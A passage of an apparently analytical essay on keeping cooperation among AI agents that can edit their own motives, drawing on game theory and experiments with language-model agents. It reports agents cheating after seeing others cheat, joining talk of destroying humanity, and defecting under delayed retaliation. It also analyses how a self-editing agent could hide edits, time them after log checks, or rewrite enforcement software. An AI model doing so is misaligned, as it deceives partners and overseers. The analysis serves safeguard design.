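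The models' behavior changed a lot in these experiments, but their trained motives did not, because their weights were fixed. The change in behavior mostly stayed within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. The rule the agents broke was also not a cooperative norm, since breaking it took nothing from the other agents.

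These agents resemble Bicchieri's norm followers, who stop complying when they learn that others don't comply and that nobody minds. Restoring their expectation that others will comply and will object to cheating might be enough to make them comply again, but it wouldn't work on agents that had copied a motive to cheat.

### Agents that train on their own behavior

Repeated behavior can become more lasting if agents learn from it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, which looks at systems that improve themselves without outside help. They collected examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, of agents embracing an invented religion called Crustafarianism and joining a discussion about destroying human civilization instead of objecting. These conversations were selected, and some may be role-play, so they don't show how common such behavior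 is or what the agents wanted.

The researchers also ran two controlled systems for 20 rounds each, using the small model Qwen3-8B. In one, agents set each other questions and used the results to update their weights. In the other, they discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers tested whether a standard attack could make the agents comply with harmful requests.

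In the system that changed weights, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 5-point scale. In the system that changed only memory, harmfulness rose more slowly but truthfulness fell faster. Changing weights comes closer to changing motives, but an agent's weaker defense against attacks doesn't prove that its motives have changed. The agents were also easy to attack from the start.

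Wang and colleagues argue that this decline is inevitable in a closed system. Their proof shows that such a system can't gain new information about human values after it is cut off, but not that it must lose what it already has. Their argument for that loss also assumes that behavior missing from the training data tends to fade.

Rare behavior can easily be absent from a random sample. If a kind of response makes up a share s of all agents' responses, the probability that a random sample of N responses contains none of it is (1 − s)^N. For a kind that makes up one in 1,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

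This could be a problem for punishment, which is rare in a group where nearly everyone cooperates. Agents that trained on a record of their own conduct would see plenty of cooperation but hardly any punishment. They might lose the motive to punish without any agent choosing to delete it. Wang and colleagues suggest having an outside verifier filter the training data and regularly adding data from outside the system. To protect the motive to punish, the added data would have to include examples of agents punishing offences that rarely occur in the group.

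## Choosing partners and meeting one's own kind

Punishers make cheating unprofitable by taking something from the cheat, but cheating can also be unprofitable without punishers if cheats mostly meet other cheats. Assortment, the tendency of agents to meet their own type more often than they would by chance, can favor cooperative motives even when agents can't see each other's motives.

### Why it helps to meet your own kind

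Suppose nearly everyone in a population cooperates and a few defectors appear. Let r be the probability that a defector's partner is another defector, even though defectors are rare. With random meetings r is close to zero, and a defector gets about 5. In general it averages

5(1 − r) + 1r = 5 − 4r,

while the cooperators, who nearly always meet each other, get 3. Defectors therefore earn less once r is above 0.5. (The observability threshold was also one half, because a cheat gets 1 instead of 5 whether its partner sees through it or is a cheat too.)

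Assortment also helps a few cooperators spread among defectors. Their average payoff is 3r, which is higher than the defectors' 1 if r is above one third. When r is between one third and one half, each type does better than the other when it is rare, so neither can drive out the other.

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculate r for several kinds of partners. It is 1/2 for siblings who each take their values from a randomly chosen parent, and 1/4 for half-siblings. If graduates learn their business values at school, r is the share who go into business with a former schoolmate. In all these cases, the partners are alike because they got their values from the same source.

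### A motive that fits the degree of assortment

Alger and Weibull then asked which motives would survive if agents couldn't see each other's motives but did meet their own type more often. They allowed almost any utility function, and the mathematics singled out a family they call Homo moralis:

utility = (1 − k) × (payoff of my act against the other's act) + k × (payoff if we both did my act).

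The weight k is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with k = 0 is selfish, while one with k = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule and does whatever would work best if everyone did it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Homo moralis values its options like this:

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperates if |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Partner cooperates | 3 | 5 − 4k | k is above 1/2 |
| Partner defects | 3k | 1 | k is above 1/3 |

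Above one half, Homo moralis cooperates whatever its partner does. Unlike a reciprocator, it would cooperate even with a known cheat and get 0.

This motive can survive anyway because of whom its carriers meet. Alger and Weibull's main result is that a population whose k equals r resists any rare newcomer that behaves differently. A newcomer meets residents with probability 1 − r and its own type with probability r, so its average payoff follows the same formula as the residents' utility. The residents already choose the act that maximizes that formula, so the newcomer can't do better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pure selfishness survives when r is zero but not when r is high.

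The threshold of one half holds only if agents must either cooperate or defect with certainty. If they can randomize, Alger and Weibull's formula gives no cooperation up to k = 1/4 and full cooperation only at k = 2/3 and above. At k = 1/2, agents cooperate two thirds of the time. An altruist's behavior changes at the same two weights, as the calculation for moderate altruism showed.

That match is probably not a coincidence. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's central result and a way to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if agents can randomize or coordinate on taking different roles. If they can randomize, any stable preference would lead to the same behavior as ordinary altruism. *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity* (Newton, 2014) finds that the result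 also fails if the degree of assortment can itself evolve. This seriously limits how well the result applies to agents that can change whom they meet as well as what they want.

Developers can already train an AI agent to act on this motive. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 400 worked examples based on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players move in turn. The moral version learned from the choices and reasoning of a Homo moralis with k = 0.5. According to Alger and Weibull's result, that value suits agents whose r is also 0.5. A company could raise r by having many copies of one model deal mostly with each other, but a copy that later edited itself would keep the same partners.

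### Editing after the match

Assortment deters a defector only because many of its partners are defectors too. Suppose r is 0.6. A newcomer that inherited its selfishness averages 5 − 4 × 0.6 = 2.6, less than the cooperators' 3. But an agent that grew up as a cooperator, found cooperative partners and then deleted its moral motive would keep those partners and get 5.

The school example shows why. When a school starts teaching selfishness, all its graduates become selfish, so those who team up with a schoolmate get a selfish partner. If only one graduate makes itself selfish, its schoolmates still have the old values.

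A Homo moralis with k = 0.6 wouldn't want to make this edit, because by its present motives defecting against a cooperator is worth only 2.6. An agent that judged by material payoff would make it at once, unless the edit soon changed its company. Suppose it keeps its old partners for ten rounds, gaining 20 units in all, and from then on meets defectors with probability r:

| r | Loss per round after the first ten | Rounds until the 20 units are gone |
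|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |

Simulations of agents on networks resemble this situation, because an agent can change its strategy while its neighbors stay the same. *How mutation alters fitness of cooperation in networked evolutionary games* (2017) reports that random changes hurt cooperation regardless of the network or how many agents were cooperating, because they easily break up local clusters of cooperators. In networks where everyone has a similar number of neighbors, the harm was greatest when cooperation was common. Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, found the same harm with different payoff functions. Networks in which a few agents have very many neighbors were the most vulnerable. Agents that edit their own motives could do more damage than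 these random changes, since they would choose the moment when they had the most to gain.

An agent that edits its motives can also end up among agents like itself if its neighbors copy the edit. When A deletes its guilt and its partner B copies the deletion, A's payoff falls from 5 to 1. A loses its advantage because cooperation around it has collapsed. The norm recovers only if agents elsewhere still cooperate and others copy them instead.

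Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, worked out when copying favors cooperation. In their model, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Agents inherit their behavior but may later copy someone else. With probability a, the one they copy from is the partner they just played with, and otherwise it is a random member of the population. Each attempt succeeds with probability T. If cooperation and defection are equally easy to copy, cooperation takes over when

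c < b × aT/(1 − T).

If b is twice c and copying works half the time, a must be above one half. The rule works because a defector that has just received help may copy its helper. The help gives it more offspring, and if it has copied its helper, it tends to pass cooperation on to them.

This kind of assortment can undermine itself. If defection is easier to copy than cooperation, the two may coexist. Cohen and colleagues found that when they do, selection lowers a, so agents copy their own partners less, and both cooperation and average payoffs fall.

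### Letting agents choose their partners

Partner choice can change an agent's company much faster than inheritance can. Suppose B leaves A as soon as A defects, and after that only other defectors will deal with A. A gets 5 and then 1 per round, so it is level with an honest agent after two rounds and behind from the third. But if A can find a new trusting partner every round, it gets 5 each time. Leaving a cheat protects the norm only if the cheat's next partner can recognize it, from its motives or from a record of what it did. (Ending a partnership is the same act as the exclusion discussed earlier, but here B does it just to find someone better.)

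Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, study which motives prevail when agents choose their own partners. In their model, everyone has a partner, and an arrangement is stable if each pair plays an equilibrium given the partners' motives and no two agents would both rather leave their partners for each other. Partners may toss a coin to decide who takes which role. A motive prevails if agents who have it earn at least as much material payoff as agents with any other motive, in every stable arrangement and however common each motive is.

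When motives are visible, partner choice makes some simple kinds of altruism safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, an agent that wants the highest total payoff for the pair always cooperates, so a selfish partner would exploit it. Their total would be 5, but two of these altruists would get a total of 6 together. Two exploited altruists would therefore leave their partners for each other, and the selfish agents would be left to play one another and get 1 each.

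The same altruist does badly in games where the best total requires unequal roles. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, a pair can earn at most 10, with 8 going to one partner and 2 to the other. An agent that cares only about the total is content with the 2, so a more selfish type can keep taking the 8.

A liking for one's own type solves this problem. Wang and Wu's 2025 version of the paper shows that even a slight liking is enough when motives are visible. Agents with this liking pair up with each other, so whenever one of them gets 2, another gets the 8, and the type averages 5. The 2026 version adds another motive that prevails. An agent with this motive wants as much as possible for itself, but values what it gets only if the pair's play maximizes their total. If it gets too little, it finds a partner like itself and they toss a coin for the better role.

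### Why hidden motives call for stronger parochialism

Both the slight liking and the constrained selfishness can fail when motives are hidden. Wang and Wu illustrate this with a game where the best total is 6, split 4 and 2. Two constrained selfish agents who each receive the 2 could leave their partners and toss a coin for roles, expecting 3 each. But agents of another type, who look the same, might accept the offer and then insist on the better role. The offer is worth 3 with a sincere partner and 1 otherwise, so if a share q of those who look alike are sincere, it is worth 1 + 2q on average. When q is below one half, this is less than 2, so the agents stay with their current partners.

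Agents that place no value on dealing with outsiders don't have this problem. Wang and Wu call them "parochial efficient". They want the highest total for the pair when the partner is of their own type, and any other match is worth 0 to them. The same offer is worth 6q to them, which is better than 0 however small q is, so they keep leaving until they find each other. Agents with only a slight liking for their own type still care about what happens in a match with an outsider, so the risk of meeting a bad one can keep them from leaving.

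Self-editing weakens this protection. In the model, agents judge strangers by public labels, which contain everything past behavior has revealed. Like the reliability scores discussed earlier, these labels can become misleading once an agent edits its motives. Self-editing also makes it unclear what counts as one's own type. If motives must match exactly, cooperation is as fragile as it is among programs that cooperate only with exact copies.

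Wang and Wu cite experiments in which letting people choose partners increased cooperation because like-minded people could find each other. That fits the theory but doesn't show that the participants were parochial. To test this, Wang and Wu suggest letting people settle into partnerships and then measuring whether they care more about the total payoff with a current partner than with someone else.

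### Cooperation inside, hostility outside

The parochial agents in this model have no reason to treat outsiders well, though they aren't hostile to them. If two such groups had to deal with each other in a fifth of their encounters and defected every time, each agent's average payoff would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 instead of 3.

Wang and Wu also describe a non-parochial arrangement that works, with two types that each care about the total payoff only when the partner belongs to the other type. If the types are equally common, everyone pairs with the other type and cooperates. If one type becomes more common, its surplus members have to pair with each other and defect, so that type earns less and the two become equally common again.

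Hostility to outsiders may be what makes cooperation inside a group last. The economist Samuel Bowles has made this argument about human evolution, partly with Herbert Gintis. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated 20 groups of 26 members each. Members could be altruistic or not, and parochial or tolerant. Altruists gave up some of their own payoff for their group. Only tolerant members gained from peaceful dealings with other groups. Parochial altruists did all the fighting, and 14 percent of the fighters died in each war. Winning groups then repopulated the losers' land.

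Tolerant, selfish members did best within a group. But groups with many parochial altruists won wars, which could outweigh the altruists' disadvantage within their own group. The population spent most of its time in one of two states: a warlike one in which nearly everyone was a parochial altruist, and a peaceful one in which nearly everyone was tolerant and selfish and the groups traded. Switches between them were rare and abrupt. In the warlike state, 3.6 percent of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles cite for early humans.

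There is some evidence that people have such motives. Choi and Bowles describe an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group. When the victim belonged to their group, they also punished ungenerous outsiders more harshly than ungenerous members.

Choi and Bowles's simulation leaves out most of the alternatives to war, so it doesn't show that cooperation needs war. They assumed that parents pair at random within each group, kept group sizes fixed in peacetime, and didn't let altruists move selectively between groups. Cooperation among siblings or freely chosen partners can last without any fighting. The simulation's result also weakens as groups get larger or as more members migrate. Anthropologists disagree about how common war was among early foragers, and Choi and Bowles call the plausibility of their account "an empirical question."

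In the simulation, each parochial altruist would have had considerably more offspring by becoming tolerant, selfish or both, even allowing for the greater risk that its group would lose a war. Selection could preserve parochial altruism only because individuals couldn't edit their own motives. If they could, those that edited for material payoff would abandon both the hostility and the altruism, while those that judged edits by their present motives might keep both and go on fighting outsiders even after the fighting had stopped helping their group.

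## Delays, contracts and rules about editing

Loyalty to a group protects cooperation only while members stay loyal. Other supports for a norm change what an agent gains, so they still work after the agent deletes its guilt or loyalty. The most familiar is the prospect that the same agents will meet again.

### How long a hidden edit can go unnoticed

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma every round, with no fixed end. A gives each round d times the weight of the one before it, because it is impatient or because the game might stop. B plays a strategy known as grim trigger, cooperating until it learns that A has defected and then defecting for good.

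A now secretly deletes its guilt and starts defecting. If B goes m rounds without noticing, A gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after that. With later rounds weighted by d, this averages 5 − 4d^m per round, compared with 3 for cooperating. Even a purely selfish A will therefore cooperate if

d^m ≥ 0.5.

At d = 0.9, the left side is 0.53 for a lag of six rounds and 0.48 for seven, so the norm tolerates the first lag but not the second. More patient agents tolerate much longer ones:

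| Weight on the next round (d) | Longest lag at which cooperation holds |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds |

If d is just the chance that the game continues, d^m is the probability that A is still playing when B finds out. The threshold is one half, as it was for observability and assortment.

More general results also show that patience can make up for delay. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) covers players who see each other's actions after a fixed delay. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) allow for delays of random length and some information that never arrives in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*. But these results show only that cooperation is possible. Friedman and Oprea (2012) point out in *A Continuous Dilemma* that patient players can just as easily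 settle on constant defection.

The threshold is also abrupt. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection travels through a social network. As conditions gradually change, the group that can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from everyone to no one.

Repeated play depends on patience rather than guilt, but an agent might be able to edit its patience too. If A's d fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the longest safe lag would drop from six rounds to three. A has no obvious reason to make itself impatient, though an edit meant to make it finish tasks faster could have that side effect.

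Language-model agents can exploit delays without being told to. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing again every second. Each change of action took effect only after a set delay, so retaliation came late. The agents cooperated most when there was no delay and much less at 5 or 10 seconds. One agent concluded that its partner must be patient because the partner hadn't yet retaliated, and chose to defect.

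Cooperation partly recovered at delays of 15 and 20 seconds, which the formula doesn't predict. Nishimoto and colleagues think slower retaliation led to fewer cycles of revenge, because the agents, prompted to be very agreeable, usually went back to cooperating soon after a defection. A simple simulation based on this idea produced the same pattern. But the agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history, which may have made it hard to connect a defection with a late response. The researchers ran only ten trials for each delay and model, all with the same personality.

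### Notice, waiting periods and logs

A group could try to shorten the lag with rules about editing. It could require public notice before an edit, impose a waiting period, or keep a log of edits that others can inspect. Suppose d is 0.9 and news takes ten rounds to reach A's partners. This is how A would do by deleting its guilt and defecting:

| Rule | Lag (m) | A's average from cheating | Does cooperation hold? |
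|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 10 | 3.61 | No |
| Public notice four rounds ahead | 6 | 2.87 | Yes |
| Private wait of four rounds | 10 | 3.61 | No |
| Log that partners read every five rounds | at most 5 | 2.64 | Yes |

Notice lets news of an edit spread before the edit takes effect. Each round of notice reduces m by one, and with ten rounds' notice A would get 1 from its first defection. The rule also needs a way to detect unannounced edits, or A will edit without giving notice.

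Advance notice of an edit can end cooperation before the edit takes effect, because it gives the relationship a known last round. Friedman and Oprea credit John Nash with showing that when the number of rounds is fixed, constant defection is the only equilibrium. A selfish B would defect in the last round before A's edit, since A will defect afterwards regardless. If A is selfish too, it would foresee this and defect one round earlier, and so on back to the announcement. Partners who feel real guilt could keep cooperating until the edit.

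Requiring agents to give notice before they edit their motives strongly deters bad edits, but it can deter good ones too. An agent that wants to remove a cruel streak would have to announce that it has one. Partners might misread the announcement and leave, and anyone who profits from the cruelty would have time to bribe or threaten the agent into keeping it.

A private waiting period postpones the gain from cheating and the later loss by the same number of rounds. It therefore doesn't change m, and an agent that wants the edit today will still want it when the wait is over.

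A wait can still stop edits that depend on timing. If the wait is longer than the gap between B's move or inspection and A's reply, A can't delete its guilt in time to exploit B. It also slows imitation. In the earlier example where the share of agents without guilt doubled every round, a ten-round wait for each edit would have given reciprocators time to notice the defections and respond before most of them had lost their guilt.

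But a waiting period also delays repairs. If a harmful motive makes an agent take 2 units from others each round, a 20-round wait lets it take another 40. The rule could let agents add guilt immediately and make them wait only to remove it. Someone would then have to decide which edits count as improvements, and an agent could present new anger at outsiders as a stricter conscience.

With a log, m depends on how often partners read it. If they read it on a fixed schedule, A can edit itself just after an inspection, so inspections must be at most six rounds apart to deter cheating at d = 0.9. Random inspections can be less frequent, because A gives earlier rounds more weight, so an early discovery reduces its gain by more than a late one increases it. If B checks the log after each round with probability q, A doesn't gain by cheating as long as q is at least (1 − d)/d, which is one in nine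 at d = 0.9.

A must not be able to tamper with the log, and the log must cover everything that influences A's behavior. A record of only its written values would miss changes to its memory or model weights. The log can also discourage repairs, because an agent that corrects a harmful motive leaves lasting proof that it had one. If partners would shun it for five rounds, it would lose 10 units, so it might keep the motive and say nothing.

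### Whether people want to be bound

Rules like these would be easier to introduce if agents wanted them. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) tested whether people would choose to protect their own judgment from bias. In their experiments, 9,323 participants acted as advisors, each recommending one of two products to a client who knew nothing about either product.

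One product had a 60 percent chance of paying the client $2. The other had either an 80 or a 40 percent chance, and the advisor saw one random draw from it as a clue. The advisor also learned which recommendation would earn a 15-cent commission. All advisors got both pieces of information before deciding, but some saw the commission first and others saw the clue first. When the clue and the commission favored different products, 79 percent of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that earned the commission, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the clue first.

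In the main experiment, advisors could choose whether to see the clue or the commission first. Some had to give up 5 cents to see the clue first, and 30 percent of them did. Others had to give up 5 cents to see the commission first, and 41 percent did. Advisors who made more selfish choices in a separate task were more likely to want the commission first.

Some advisors could later choose to make a recommendation before learning their commission. Of those who had preferred to see the clue first, 54.5 percent did so, compared with 31 percent of the others.

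The researchers gave advisors their preferred order only 75 percent of the time, which let them separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose it. When the clue and the commission conflicted, seeing the clue first made advisors who had wanted the commission first 9.8 percentage points less likely to make the self-serving recommendation. The effect was about the same, 9 points, for advisors who had wanted to see the clue first.

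If the same is true of rules about editing, a voluntary rule would miss many of the agents that most need it, while a compulsory one could still work on them. But the comparison is loose, because the order changed what advisors paid attention to and believed, not what they wanted. The advisors also couldn't win their clients' trust by binding themselves, since clients saw only the recommendation. Agents that could attract partners by binding themselves would have more reason to do so.

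### Why contracts work on selfish agents

A contract can make cooperation worthwhile even for an agent that feels no guilt and doesn't expect to meet its partner again. Suppose A and B agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 3 units. Their payoffs are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| You defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

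Under the contract, cooperating gives you 3 whatever the other player does, and defecting never gives you more than 2. Any payment above 2 makes cooperation a dominant strategy. Unlike guilt, the contract works even if the players don't trust each other, because the compensation protects a cooperator from exploitation. If both cooperate, neither pays anything. Deleting guilt doesn't change what either player would owe for defecting.

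Someone still has to detect who defected and collect the payment, and the defector has to own enough to pay. The contract also has to bind both sides. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, cite a result that payments promised by each player separately don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They add that some losses are hard to compensate, because what one agent treasures may be worth little to another.

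Contracts can work better than repeated play when delays are long. In repeated play, the worst B can do to A is defect forever, but a contract can require a larger payment to make up for a longer delay. To deter defection at d = 0.9, a payment collected seven rounds after the defection must be above 4.2, and one collected after 20 rounds must be above about 16.5.

A mediator, a third party that acts for any player who delegates the decision to it, can solve the problem without payments. It follows a plan that everyone knows in advance. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. When B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. When B doesn't delegate, A does as well by delegating as by defecting. If A deletes its guilt after delegating, the outcome stays the same unless A can take the decision back. As with commitments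 in an agent's own code, the players must trust whoever runs the system.

### Comparing the options among AI agents

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. They used six language models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, told each to maximize its own points, and matched them in every combination.

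In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 80 percent, and players could see the last three rounds. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round and saw either only their partner's record or that record plus those of the partner's earlier partners. For contracts and mediators, each agent made a proposal, the agents voted, and each player then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

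The scores below are average payoffs, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
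| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism to support cooperation, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected, and selection then removed GPT-4o. With repetition, contracts or mediators, selection favored models that cooperated. Similarly, agents that edited their motives for material payoff would probably delete guilt where nothing enforces cooperation but have little reason to delete it where a contract does.

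The reputation results are a reason for caution about edit logs, because giving the agents more information made them cooperate less. They were also less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. A complete log may do little good if its readers don't reward agents whose logs are clean.

Contracts didn't benefit all the models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have gotten if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. The agents were fairly good at writing contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 percent of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. The researchers ran each combination only three times. Their software also carried out every contract and mediator's plan exactly, so the scores don't show what happens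 when enforcement is slow or unreliable.

### When agents can change the rules too

An agent that can rewrite itself may also be able to rewrite the log, the contract or the software that enforces the contract. Selfish agents have some reason to leave a shared contract alone, because scrapping it would lower each agent's payoff from 3 to 1. But an agent that secretly exempted itself would get 5. The group could add a rule against exemptions, but it would then need to protect that rule too, which leads to a regress much like the one with metanorms.

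Agents' motives can also affect which rules they choose. Frey and Atkisson (2019), in *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes*, modeled players who change the game instead of themselves. They used 144 simple games in which two players each rank four outcomes. The player who had earned more in the first game chose a similar game to play next, and kept switching until no similar game looked better.

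Both players have the same favorite outcome in a quarter of these games. Among the games where players stopped, the share was half for selfish players, 100 percent for those who also wanted a high total payoff, and zero for those who also wanted to come out ahead of the other player.

This is encouraging for pairs of selfish agents, but the benefit quickly disappears in larger groups, where selfish players settle on games that suit only the player choosing the game. The finding also suggests that a motive edit could change the rules indirectly. If an agent in charge of the rules became competitive, it might start replacing fair rules.

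Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse*, tested language-model agents that write their own laws. Groups of five shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. They could propose laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or remove a member. Rehm ran 40 simulations for each condition, using eight models, and counted how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

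| Fishery | Without laws | With their own laws |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enough for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for everyone | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When there was too little fish, a group could avoid starvation by removing members early. Agents often proposed this, but when a preview of the law's effects named the member it would remove, only 1.6 percent of the proposals passed. Survival rose to 27.5 percent when the group started with 100 units in a shared treasury, and also when the agents could reason for longer.

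Rehm then varied when one removal law would take effect. Voters approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named a member it would remove immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would come later and the preview showed no victim. The gap remained when voters saw the full code, with approval at 4 percent for the immediate version and 35 percent for the delayed one. Most voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had understood it.

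Public notice of a motive edit could also fail to prevent harm if the edit is delayed. An agent might announce that it will delete its guilt once a condition is met, and its partners might accept this because nothing changes today. A useful notice would have to identify who could lose from the edit. Even that may not be enough, since 33 percent of voters still approved the delayed removal when the ballot named the future victim.

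The votes also depended heavily on wording. When fish were scarce, agents approved their own removal 91 percent of the time after reading one added sentence about duty to the community, but only 2.5 percent of the time when the sentence was about self-interest. A rule that needs majority consent offers little protection if one sentence can change so many votes.

Rehm's agents could change their laws but not the software that tested each proposal and rejected any that didn't balance the accounts. If they had been able to rewrite that software, a majority could have passed a law crediting themselves with fish that nobody had caught.
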